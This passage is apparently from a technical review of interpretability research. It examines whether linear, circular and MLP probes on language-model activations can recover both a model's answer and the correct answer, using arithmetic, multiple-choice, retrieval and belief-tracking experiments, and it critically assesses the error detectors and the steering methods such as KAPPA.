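Computer scientists call this pattern XOR (exclusive or) when the positive label marks the cases that differ. Suppose the activation contains t and m along two directions and nothing else of use. A linear probe then computes w₁t + w₂m + β, with weights w₁ and w₂ and offset β, and the result should be positive for "right" and negative for "wrong". The two "right" rows require w₁ + w₂ + β > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + β > 0, which add to give β > 0. The two "wrong" rows require w₁ − w₂ + β < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + β < 0, which add to give β < 0. No weights and offset can satisfy all four conditions, and the same kind of argument works for any number of options.

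The best linear rule classifies three of the four rows correctly. For example, with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and β = −1, it outputs "right" only when both signals are +1, so it misclassifies the row where both are −1. If the four rows are equally common, logistic regression instead sets both weights to zero and outputs 0.5 every time. This is because half the cases are right at each value of t and at each value of m, so neither signal correlates with the label. If the model is right 90% of the time, the constant output becomes 0.9 but the AUROC stays at 0.5, as long as both options remain equally common among the right answers and among the wrong ones.

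A researcher can get around this by reading t and m with separate probes and checking whether the outputs match, because the comparison is the nonlinear step that a single linear probe lacks. But many published correctness probes are single linear classifiers and still do much better than chance, so they must be using another signal or an imbalance in the errors.

An imbalance in the model's errors can be enough by itself for one probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model errs only by choosing option +1 when the truth is −1, the row with t = +1 and m = −1 never occurs, and t − m + 1 is positive for every right answer and negative for every wrong one. The probe would be perfect on this data but would classify every error in the opposite direction as right.

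A further signal could be a property that tends to go with mistakes, such as an obscure subject. Or the model itself may have computed whether the two answers match. If one recodes t and m as 1 and 0, then

agreement = 1 − t − m + 2(t AND m)

where t AND m is 1 only if both are 1. A linear probe can already read t and m, so the only missing part is the AND, and one nonlinear layer can supply it.

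Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to do this on a large scale. The networks received 100 yes-or-no inputs, three of them active at a time, and had to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs with 1,000 nonlinear units. Every unit contributed to every pair, and a weighted sum of the units recovered each AND with some error. Other weighted sums of the same units can give any other function of two inputs, including whether they agree. With about ten or more active inputs, training began to produce cruder solutions, especially in networks with few units. Because the networks were trained for exactly this task, the results show that such a signal takes little computation, but not that language models compute it.

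Evidence from language models is mixed. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, concerns experiments in which linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read XORs that the model had no obvious use for. One commenter tried to replicate this on another model with product reviews, where the two features were a name placed before the review and the review's sentiment. Probes for each feature were over 90% accurate, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%, the most a linear rule can get from those two signals alone. The commenter had low confidence in this result. Another commenter found that XOR probes on Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of training.

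A further comment suggests how an XOR signal might arise by accident. If a model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present, the activation contains a small extra term:

h = t·u + m·v + 0.1·t·m·z

With t and m again coded as +1 and −1, the product t·m is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a probe along z recovers correctness. This works only if z points outside the plane of u and v. Correctness therefore needs its own third direction. In this example, the correctness signal is also ten times weaker than either answer's, so a probe would need cleaner activations or more training examples to find it.

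## What happens in arithmetic, where both answers are known exactly?

Arithmetic is a good place to compare the two probes because neither the correct-answer label nor the model-answer label depends on a judgement about wording. Each sum has one correct result, which a computer can calculate for any number of test cases. Sun and colleagues trained both probes on Gemma 2 2B IT, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, while it added pairs of three-digit numbers.

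Sun and colleagues ran the model on 319,972 sums with totals below 1,000, and it got 3,329 of them wrong, about 1%. All but one of the wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit, while 66% had the wrong tens digit and 16% the wrong ones digit. The researchers therefore trained their probes to predict only the first digit. They grouped the sums by the first digit of the model's answer, which runs from 2 to 9, and took 100 sums from each group, with right and wrong answers about equally common overall. For each layer, they trained a separate probe on the activations at the equals sign for 560 of these 800 sums and tested it on the other 240.

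### Why the first digit goes wrong

A model that writes one digit at a time has to write the hundreds digit before the columns that may carry into it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, suggest that models look only one column ahead. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3, the tens digits to 9 and the ones digits to 12. The carry from the ones turns the 9 into a 10, which carries into the hundreds and makes the answer 402. The tens digits alone don't determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4, so a model that looked only one column ahead would have to guess.

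Baeumel and colleagues found that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B got the first digit wrong mainly when the tens digits added up to 9. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so guessing in those cases would give about 95% accuracy on the first digit. Baeumel and colleagues calculated 97.4%, which is close to what the models achieved, but they treated the 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. Gemma-7B scored 97% to 98%, so it probably takes the ones column into account at least some of the time.

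If most of the errors in Sun and colleagues' data are of this kind, the wrong digit is usually next to the right one. A probe that narrowed the answer to two neighbouring digits and picked one at random would be right on about half of the error trials, compared with one in eight for blind guessing.

### Reading a digit as an angle

Sun and colleagues compared linear regression, a ten-class logistic probe, an MLP probe (a small neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units) and a circular probe. The circular probe computes two weighted sums of the activation h and turns them into an angle:

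θ = atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h)

digit = 10 × θ / 360°

The two sums are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and atan2 gives the direction of that point from the origin, between 0 and 360 degrees. Each digit has its own direction, 36 degrees from the next. For a 7, the angle should be 252 degrees, so at distance 1 from the origin, w₁ · h is about −0.95 and w₂ · h about −0.31. Doubling both sums leaves the angle unchanged, so the point's distance from the origin doesn't affect the probe's output. Computing the angle is a nonlinear step, so the probe isn't strictly linear, although it uses the activation only through two weighted sums.

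Regression did badly at every layer, probably because the digits don't lie in order along one direction. The other three probes improved with depth and levelled off at about 92% accuracy in predicting the model's digit in the last four or five layers. The circular probe did as well as the logistic one using a fifth as many weight vectors.

The idea for a circular probe came from earlier work. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) read each digit of a number from its own circle and recovered all the digits in 91% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. When they instead used a single circle for the entire number, with 2,000 values spaced 0.18 degrees apart, they recovered the number in under 1% of cases. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe numbers as points on a helix,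 which combines circles of several periods with a straight line that represents size.

A successful circular probe doesn't prove that the digits form a circle, though. The first digits in Sun and colleagues' sums run from 2 to 9, or from 72 to 324 degrees, which leaves a gap of 108 degrees. The probe would work just as well if the digits lay on an open arc. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports such an arrangement in Qwen3-4B, where the digits lie in order along a curve with 0 and 9 far apart. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) argues more generally that probe accuracy alone can't establish that activations form a particular shape, or that the shape represents the concept the researcher had in mind. A circular probe can also miss information that is present. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), it failed to recover the output digit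 in one group of models that did the additions well.

### What 90% accuracy means on the error trials

With the correct digit as the label, the logistic, circular and MLP probes again reached more than 90% in the deepest layers.

This is an average over right and wrong answers, but it sets a minimum for the wrong ones. Let R be the probe's accuracy when the model is right and E its accuracy on error trials. Half the cases are errors, so

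(R + E) / 2 = 0.90, and therefore E = 1.80 − R

R can't exceed 1, so E is at least 0.80. If the probe also makes mistakes when the model is right, E has to be higher. A probe that only copied the model's digit would have an E of 0, and one that guessed between two neighbouring digits would have an E of about 0.5.

The same reasoning gives the model-answer probe an accuracy of at least 84% on error trials. If this figure and the other probe's 80% hold for the same test cases, both probes are right on at least 64% of the errors, since 80 + 84 − 100 = 64. So for most of the model's mistakes, the probes can recover from the same activation both the digit the model is about to write and the digit it should have written. The test set has only about 120 error trials, so a figure of 80% is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

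### Does the probe do the addition itself?

The correct digit might be readable without the model having computed it. If the activation contains the two operands (the numbers to be added), the probe could learn to add them. One might expect this to be beyond a linear probe, but it isn't. Suppose the activation stores the sizes of a and b along two directions. A logistic probe can then give each digit k the score

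k(a + b)/100 − k(k + 1)/2

and the highest score always belongs to the first digit of the sum. For 147 + 255, the scores for 3, 4 and 5 are 6.06, 6.08 and 5.10, so the probe correctly picks 4. The margin is only 0.02, so the stored sizes would have to be very precise.

Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by training MLP probes to read the operands at layer 5. The probes read each of the six digits with 88% to 100% accuracy. If their errors are independent, they get the hundreds and tens digits of both operands all correct about 82% of the time, and those four digits are enough to determine the first digit of most sums. A probe that did its own addition should therefore have done well at layer 5, but the correct-answer probes became accurate only in much deeper layers.

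The control is necessary because accuracy could rise late even if the probe itself does the addition. Wen and colleagues found a similar rise in Qwen3-4B, where probes for the digits of a sum stayed near chance until layer 24 of 36 and then improved suddenly. The operands might not have been present at the probed position before then, whereas in Gemma they were evidently present by layer 5.

This makes it unlikely that the probe does the whole addition from the raw operands, but the result applies only to the operands as layer 5 encodes them. A later layer might hold the column totals and a rough estimate of the carry, and the probe could combine those much more easily. An MLP with 560 training examples may also be unable to learn addition from one encoding but able to learn it from another. Training the operand probes at the deep layers as well, and comparing probes of different capacity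 there, would help determine how much of the addition the probe does.

Sun and colleagues think the probes probably refine "partial, noisy information about the result" that the model fails to decode fully. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) fits this explanation. Its probes estimated the result of a calculation at each layer, and the estimates gradually approached the true value, although some layers made them worse.

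### Flagging an error when two probes disagree

A probe for the correct answer and a probe for the model's answer can be combined into an error detector without further training. The detector runs both probes on the activation and flags an error if they predict different digits. Sun and colleagues built three detectors this way, from pairs of logistic, circular and MLP probes.

Two detectors were also trained directly on the correctness label. One was a single MLP, and the other was a joint circular probe, which computes two angles θ₁ and θ₂ and outputs σ(θ₁ − θ₂). The probe's training labels contain no digits, so the angles need not represent the two answers. They probably don't, because matching answers would then give equal angles and an output of 0.5, which is neither "right" nor "wrong".

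Most of the five detectors exceeded 90% accuracy in the deeper layers, compared with 50% for guessing. The best accuracy was 95.4% with two examples in the prompt, 95.8% with one and 94.6% with none. The disagreement rule's accuracy is weaker evidence about the correct answer than the correct-answer probe's accuracy, because on an error trial the rule succeeds whenever the two outputs differ, even if neither is the correct digit.

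The detectors would also do less well on ordinary sums, where errors are rare. Suppose a detector is 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers, and the model makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 sums. It flags 95 of the mistakes, but also 495 of the 9,900 correct answers, so about five in six flags are false alarms.

### From plain sums to word problems

Sun and colleagues then used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. They kept the problems that need only addition, replaced the numbers with random ones between 100 and 999, and told the model to write each step as an equation. In one problem, a baker has 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of different flours. The total is 2,645, but the model answered 2,745.

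The researchers took one step from each response, for a total of 685 steps, roughly half of them wrong. New probes trained on these steps read the model's digit with about 92% accuracy (85% for the circular probe) and the correct digit with 80% to 90% accuracy. By the earlier calculation, accuracy for the correct digit was at least 60% to 80% on the wrong steps. The detectors also reached 80% to 90% accuracy.

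Detectors trained only on plain sums did almost as well on the word problems, at around 85%, so the model seems to represent the digits similarly in both settings. The similarity has limits, since the best detector reached 72% when the model wrote its reasoning freely. In that setting, a logistic probe still read the model's digit with 87% accuracy, but the correct digit with only 64%. Copying the model's answer would give the correct digit 50% of the time, and a probe that scores 64% overall could be right on as few as 28% of the trials where the model was wrong.

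Probes transfer even less well to a different kind of problem. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a correctness probe on Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of 0.955 on mathematics problems, and 20 training problems were enough. Probes trained on mathematics scored only 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC, a set of science questions, while probes trained on ARC itself scored 0.63 to 0.69.

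Sun and colleagues also used a detector to prompt corrections. When it flagged a step, they added a sentence such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:" and had the model recalculate. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. The best wording fixed 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and changed none of the correct ones. A wording that called the step "definitely wrong" fixed only 16 and made one correct step wrong. If half of the 685 steps were wrong, 21 corrections are about 6% of all errors. The model may mostly have repeated its first answer, which would explain why it fixed few errors and rarely changed correct steps.

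Wen and colleagues tried re-prompting on longer sums. It fixed 0.08% of the wrong digits in Qwen3-4B, 8.4% in Qwen3-8B and 17.6% in Gemma-3-4B, but overall accuracy fell in all three models. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 79.9%, even though the paper reports that 99.98% of the correct digits stayed the same. These figures are inconsistent unless the added text caused errors that the 99.98% figure leaves out.

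### Other models and longer sums

Sun and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft that splits numbers into tokens differently. Both digits were again readable with over 90% accuracy. In Gemma, mixing in subtraction or using numbers of up to five digits made little difference.

In the closest replication by another group, Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They trained logistic probes on the last layer's activations from just before the model wrote the fifth digit of the answer.

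| Probe target | Sun and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B IT | Wen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's digit | about 92% | 98.8% |
| Correct digit | over 90% | 94.9% |
| Whether the model is right | over 90% for most detectors | 82.4% |

The 82.4% comes from a single logistic probe, which cannot compare two answers, so one would expect a lower figure.

The 94.9% for the correct digit is much harder to interpret than Sun and colleagues' figure. Wen and colleagues balanced the data separately for each target. For the correct-digit probe, this presumably means that every digit was equally common, not that half the model's answers were wrong. They count 705 errors at this position. If these came from all 10,000 sums, the model was right about 93% of the time, and a probe that copied the model's answer would score about 93%.

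In another experiment, they measured the error trials directly by replacing every digit the model wrote with the one an MLP correct-answer probe predicted. This fixed 32% of the wrong digits in Qwen3-4B, 34% in Gemma-3-4B and 42% in Qwen3-8B, and left 97% to 99% of the right ones unchanged. These correction rates are far below the 80% minimum in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The task is harder, but the training data probably matter too. The probes were trained on ordinary output, in which most digits are correct, so a probe can usually be right by matching the model's own answer.

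Wen and colleagues also try to explain the errors. They define the carry potential Φ of a column as the total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the one after that divided by 100, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 147 + 255, the hundreds column has Φ = 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. They suggest that the model estimates Φ with random noise and then rounds the estimate down. Fitting this to Qwen3-4B's errors gave noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05. At that level, a potential of 1.02 would fall below 1 about a third of the time, and a potential of 1.5 practically never would. As this predicts, the errors cluster where Φ is near a whole number, and 93% of the 705 errors are off by one. The estimated noise rises to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five.

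On this account, an activation behind a wrong digit still encodes the column total well but the carry poorly. An MLP probe identified the column total, out of 28 possible values, with 89% accuracy on data that were half errors, so its accuracy on the errors was at least 79%. When Wen and colleagues computed the digit from separate probes for the column total and the carry potential, they fixed 42% of the errors. When they used the true carry instead of the probe's estimate, they fixed 69%. This supports Sun and colleagues' cautious reading that the correct digit may often be recoverable because the activation contains the information needed to compute it, even if the model never did so.

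Limited evidence from much larger models points the other way. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) decoded ranked lists of numbers from the activations of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on tasks that included adding two numbers the models first had to recall. In most tasks, the recalled values were about as easy to recover when the model answered incorrectly as when it answered correctly. But the correct sum appeared 10 to 16 times more often when the model answered correctly, which suggests that in most failures the model had never formed it. The method detects numbers near the top of a ranking, so a probe trained on error trials might still find weaker traces of the sum.

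## Do both answers coexist outside arithmetic?

Park and colleagues ran the broadest search outside arithmetic for two answers in one activation. They trained one probe to predict the correct answer and another to predict the model's answer on eleven sets of multiple-choice questions. The correct-answer probe was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the model on questions that invite common misconceptions, but hardly any better on science and mathematics exam questions.

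### Eleven sets of questions

The two main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each prompt listed three or four options and ended with a phrase such as "The correct answer is (", so the next token had to be an option's symbol. The probes read the activation at the last token of that phrase. Park and colleagues asked each question several times with the options in different orders, so that every position was correct equally often and a probe couldn't score well by favouring one.

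The model-answer probes were often more than 90% accurate. The table shows how the correct-answer probe did on seven of the sets for Llama. TruthfulQA contains the misconception questions, BBQ tests for social bias, BBH-Algorithmic consists of logic puzzles, and MMLU STEM and ARC-Challenge are science questions. GSM8K contains the school word problems from the previous section. Here they have four options, and the model has no room to reason.

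| Question set | Options | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Probe and model agree | Probe right when model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ-Age | 3 | 59.9% | 89.1% | 59.2% | 75–87% |
| TruthfulQA | 4 | 56.7% | 76.3% | 62.1% | 45–66% |
| BBQ-Religion | 3 | 67.6% | 78.1% | 79.1% | 32–48% |
| BBH-Algorithmic | 4 | 45.1% | 50.7% | 62.1% | 10–40% |
| GSM8K | 4 | 32.6% | 36.6% | 53.7% | 6–37% |
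| ARC-Challenge | 3 | 85.0% | 85.2% | 98.0% | 1–7% |
| MMLU STEM | 4 | 54.7% | 54.9% | 91.1% | 0–10% |

The last column, which covers the error trials, matters most. Park and colleagues give overall accuracies, which limit what the probe's accuracy on error trials can be. When the probe and the model choose different options, at most one of them is right. On TruthfulQA, suppose the probe alone is right on x% of the questions and the model alone on y%. Then x − y = 19.6, the difference between their accuracies, and x + y is at most 37.9, the share of questions on which they disagree. So x lies between 19.6 and 28.75. Since the model is wrong on 43.3% of the questions, the probe recovers the correct option on 45% to 66% of the errors. Picking at random among the three options the model rejected would recover it on 33% of them.

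On MMLU STEM, the probe recovers the correct option on at most 10% of Llama's errors, even though nearly half of Llama's answers were wrong, which provided many training examples where its answer differed from the correct one. A probe trained on such data will still predict Llama's answer if the activation contains only weak evidence for any other option. So when Llama gets a science question wrong, its activation usually seems to contain little information about the correct option that a linear probe can use.

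Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar, with gains of 21.3 points on TruthfulQA and 0.2 on MMLU STEM, except that the gain on BBQ-Religion was only 0.7. The gap also shrinks as models grow. On TruthfulQA it was 22 points for Qwen3 4B, 14 for Qwen3 14B and about 10 for Qwen3 32B.

### Does the model know the answer it doesn't give?

Park and colleagues conclude that many failures come from how a model uses its knowledge rather than from a lack of it. But the gains are largest on the question sets where a probe might find the right option without relying on knowledge of the answer.

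BBQ is the clearest case. About half of its questions don't give enough information to answer, so the right option is "undetermined". Llama chose this option on only about 13% of the BBQ-Age questions, so it must have missed it on at least 37%. Llama got 40% of the questions wrong, so these misses account for nearly all of its errors. The probe chose "undetermined" about 51% of the time. To correct most of Llama's errors, it only had to recognise which questions lack the deciding fact and where the "undetermined" option is listed. The activation does contain that information, but it could come from something as simple as the length of the text, which is probably longer when it includes the deciding fact.

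TruthfulQA may have a similar weakness. Its wrong options include popular myths, and its right options may tend to be worded more cautiously. A probe could then score well by preferring cautious wording, without detecting truth. Park and colleagues tested other sets of randomly drawn wrong options, and accuracy varied little, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.5 points. This doesn't rule out the problem, because the right options stayed the same and the new wrong ones came from the same source. A better control, which the paper doesn't report, would be a classifier trained only on the text of the questions and options. If it also reached 76%, the probe's accuracy would be weak evidence that the model has hidden knowledge.

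The comparison also favours the probe because the probe trained on 2,208 labelled TruthfulQA prompts, while the model answered without any examples. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined how much this matters in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Their probe read the last-layer activation after a question and a candidate answer, and estimated whether the answer was correct. They compared its estimates with the probabilities the model gave to each candidate.

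| Accuracy | BoolQ, GPT2-XL | BoolQ, GPT-J | SciQ, GPT2-XL | SciQ, GPT-J | CREAK, GPT2-XL | CREAK, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own choice | 61.8% | 61.8% | 76.1% | 84.1% | 51.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe's choice | 62.9% | 62.5% | 78.8% | 88.6% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

The probe's advantage is small on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), moderate on SciQ (science questions) and large on CREAK (true and false claims). On CREAK, however, the models' own answers were no better than chance. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would likely change these results, so part of the 21-point gap for GPT-J may be due to a bad prompt.

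They also fine-tuned GPT2-XL itself on correct question-answer pairs. The fine-tuned model beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost to it by 1.7 on BoolQ. This suggests that much of a probe's lead can come from training on the task. One could test the same explanation for TruthfulQA by fine-tuning Llama on the probe's training questions.

A difference in accuracy also doesn't show how confident the model and the probe were. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 and a probe gives "Canberra" 0.51. The probe counts as right and the model as wrong, even though the probe has almost no evidence for Canberra. Liu and colleagues found that in most disagreements, the model, the probe or both were uncertain. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare on BoolQ and SciQ and common only on CREAK, which also had many cases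 where the probe was wrong and the model right. The probe's main strength was calibration, meaning that its probabilities matched how often it was right.

The probe's score evidently also lacked some of the information behind the model's output. A weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities beat the probe alone in four of the six comparisons, and raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ from 88.6% to 90.5%.

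### Different directions or different stages?

Park and colleagues also compared the directions that the two probes use. Adding the same vector to all four weight vectors of a four-option probe doesn't change its decisions, so only the differences between them matter, and these span a three-dimensional subspace of the activation space. To compare two such subspaces, one finds the pair of directions, one from each, with the smallest angle between them, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already chosen. The average of the three angles is 0° if the subspaces are the same and 90° if they are orthogonal.

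On the three sets with the largest gaps between probe and model, this average was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90° in later ones. Random subspaces give about 88.7°. A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how the two subspaces arrange the same examples, on a scale from 0 to 1. CKA stayed between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. The two measures are compatible because the correct answer and the model's answer are the same on many questions, so their scores will rise and fall together even if the probes compute them along perpendicular directions.

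Park and colleagues read this as evidence that the model sends the two signals along distinct directions. The angles are only weak evidence for this, because the angle between two probes can be very different from the angle between the signals they detect, as the Canberra and Sydney example showed. Probes with thousands of weights per option may also differ for reasons unrelated to the target. It would be useful to measure the angle between two correct-answer probes trained on separate halves of the data, since it might well be large too.

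Across eight question sets, larger angles between the two probes went with more disagreement between the correct-answer probe and the model. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen, but the Qwen result was not statistically significant. Some of this correlation is expected whatever the model does internally, because when the model is nearly always right, the two probes train on the same activations with nearly the same labels and end up with similar weights.

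The probes might also pick up different stages of a single answering process. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must choose an option and then find its symbol. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for these steps in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, using 2,365 school science questions. They trained four-class probes at the line break after the last option and at the tokens of "Answer: (". The probes could read the winning option from the middle layers at the line break, before the model had reached the answer phrase, but only from later layers at the answer tokens.

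They then shuffled the letters without retraining the probes, leaving the options in the same order, so that a list might run C, A, D, B. At the line break, the probes still identified the position of the winning option but no longer its letter, while near the answer they identified only the letter. The model therefore seems to select an option first and look up its letter afterwards.

The questions were easy enough that the model probably chose the correct option most of the time, so this isn't a case of two competing answers. It does offer another explanation for some of the errors in Park and colleagues' experiment. If a model settles on the right option but attaches the wrong letter, a probe could read the right option from the first step and the wrong letter from the second, even though the model never favoured a false claim. Labelling position and letter separately would show how common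 such errors are.

### Writing the probe's answer into the model

Park and colleagues next used the two probes to change the model's answers. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to an activation that gives the model-answer probe the same scores as the correct-answer probe:

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(s_c − s_m)

Here the columns of W are the weight vectors of the model-answer probe, s_m contains its scores for the options, and s_c contains the scores from the correct-answer probe. Adding Δ to the activation changes the model-answer scores by WᵀΔ, which has to equal s_c − s_m. The shortest such Δ is a weighted sum of the columns of W, because any part at right angles to them would add length without affecting the scores. Solving for the coefficients of that sum gives the formula.

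Suppose a question has two options, Sydney and Canberra, and the model-answer probe uses a single direction w of length 2, with positive scores favouring Sydney and negative scores favouring Canberra. If the model-answer probe outputs 2 and the correct-answer probe outputs −1, the model-answer score has to fall by 3. Adding w to the activation raises that score by 2² = 4, so KAPPA subtracts 0.75w and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged.

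In the main experiments, the researchers first multiplied the correct-answer scores by a factor α, which was 30 when they changed one layer and 10 when they changed several. With α = 30, the target in the example is −30, and KAPPA subtracts eight copies of w. This pushes the activation much further than matching the two scores would. These are the results for changes to six layers:

| Model and question set | Accuracy before | Accuracy with KAPPA | Correct-answer probe |
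|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBQ-Age | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 14B, GSM8K | 63.5% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

For Llama on TruthfulQA, a standard method that adds the same vector to every activation reached only 62.3%. KAPPA does better because how it changes an activation depends on the question.

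In each row, the model's accuracy moves towards the probe's. For Qwen3 14B on GSM8K, the probe was less accurate than the model, and KAPPA lowered the model's accuracy, to 53.0% in the version that changed a single layer. KAPPA thus writes a classifier's prediction into the model. This shows that the model-answer direction affects the output, but it can't show that the correct-answer score represents knowledge in the model, because scores from any sufficiently accurate classifier, even one that doesn't use the activations, should raise accuracy in the same way.

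Tests on other data give more evidence about what the correct-answer probe learned. Most probes transferred poorly from one question set to another, but some succeeded. For example, probes trained on TruthfulQA raised agreement on BBQ-Age by 5.7 points, although one set labelled its options with numbers and the other with letters. A general signal for truth would explain this, but so would a preference for non-committal options, which are often correct in both sets. KAPPA still helped when the researchers trained the probes on a tenth of the data, or about 221 prompts for TruthfulQA. A signal that a probe can learn from so few examples is probably simple, which fits either explanation.

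Park and colleagues also removed the options and let Qwen2.5-7B answer freely, still using the probes from the multiple-choice version. This kept the wording of the options from giving the answer away. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 41.7% to 44.2%, a much smaller gain than the multiple-choice results might lead one to expect from hidden knowledge. BBQ-Age stayed at about 90%, and GSM8K fell from 91.6% to 90.7%. The model can solve most GSM8K problems when it can write out the steps, which explains why it got only 47.8% on the multiple-choice version. Before it wrote any steps, the probe found the right option only 50.3% of the time.

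### A value that is in the prompt

If the prompt states the correct answer, there is no doubt that the model had it at some point. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* uses such prompts to study what it calls procedural hallucinations, where a model fails to report a value from its context. A prompt in its main task sets KEY1 to "apple", continues with filler text, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds more filler and then asks for KEY1. The filler repeats the wrong value twelve times to mislead the model.

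With 256 filler tokens between the evidence and the question, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 20% of the time. In about 64% of its errors, it gave another word from a list of about fifty candidates. The 73.9% accuracy mentioned earlier for a last-layer probe comes from these error trials. The same kind of probe reached only 8.3% in the middle layers, so the correct value becomes linearly readable at the answer position only late in the network. The model's own wrong answer must also be readable there, so one activation holds both answers.

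However, 73.9% is the best of four results. With 512 filler tokens, the model was never right and the probe's accuracy fell to 39.0%. In a second task, one key receives three values in turn and the model must give the first. The probe's accuracy on this task was 35.4% with 256 filler tokens and 12.4% with 512.

All four figures are far above the 2% chance level, but this is a lenient standard. The prompt in the main task assigns only two of the candidate words to keys, and the filler keeps repeating one of them. A probe that detects which candidate words are in the prompt could pick one of the two at random and be right half the time. If it also excluded the repeated word, it would nearly always be right, without any signal that links "apple" to KEY1. In the task with three values, picking one at random would give 33%, about the same as the probe's best result. Testing prompts that contain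 the same words but ask for each key equally often would show whether the probe detects the link between a word and its key or only the word's presence.

In the study's other main result, restating the correct pairing every 128 tokens raised accuracy with 1,024 filler tokens from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model can clearly report a value stated nearby. But restating the value gives the model new access to it, so we can infer little from the recovery about whether the original activation held it.

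### What is true and what a character believes

Stories about mistaken people offer another way to look for two signals, because the researcher can decide when they differ. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one about a barista, Noor, who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement about the pitcher and labelled it twice, once for whether it is true and once for whether Noor believes it:

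| Noor sees the swap | Statement | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| no | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | no |
| no | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | yes |

The two labels agree in half of the cases, so neither helps predict the other. The multiple-choice experiments had to rely on errors the model happened to make, and their labels were not balanced in this way.

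Zhu and colleagues ran Mistral-7B-Instruct on the story and the statement, and read the output of each attention head at the last token. These outputs are shorter vectors that the layer combines before adding them to the residual stream. For each head, they trained one binary probe on the truth and another on the character's belief. The truth probes were accurate for many heads, especially in the middle layers. The belief probes were at chance for most heads, but exceeded 80% accuracy for a group in the middle layers.

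Noor's belief depends on two facts, whether the statement is true and whether she saw the swap. She believes a true statement if she saw the swap and a false one if she didn't. This is the same XOR pattern discussed earlier for correctness probes, and a linear probe that has only those two facts gets at most 75% of the cases right. Since the result here was 80%, these heads probably contain a signal for the belief itself, or at least for the combination of the two facts. This conclusion is still tentative, because the best heads in a large collection will score a little too high by luck.

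The researchers also trained a single probe with four classes, one for each row of the table, and it was reasonably accurate on some of the middle-layer heads. Such a probe can be used to determine whether the character is right about the world because it picks the highest of four scores, a comparison that isn't possible with a single linear score.

These experiments test for a correct answer behind a wrong one somewhat differently from the multiple-choice studies. The probes were applied to stories with a statement but no question, and neither label was the model's own answer. When Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral what the character believed, it answered correctly in 95% of the stories where the character was right and 33% of those where the character was mistaken. In a two-option question about a mistaken character, the wrong option describes what is actually true. The probe accuracies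 cover all the stories together, so they don't show whether the character's belief was still readable when Mistral answered wrongly about a mistaken character.

Changing the heads' outputs gave mixed results. The researchers pushed the outputs of the most informative heads along the direction for "the character believes it, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on mistaken characters but fell from 95% to 85% on the others. Random directions and the direction of the binary belief probe had almost no effect. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on mistaken characters and fell from 73% to 63% on the others. The share of scenarios where DeepSeek got both versions right hardly changed, from 37% to 38%, so the push seems mostly to have made it favour one kind of answer without making it better at telling the two kinds of story apart.

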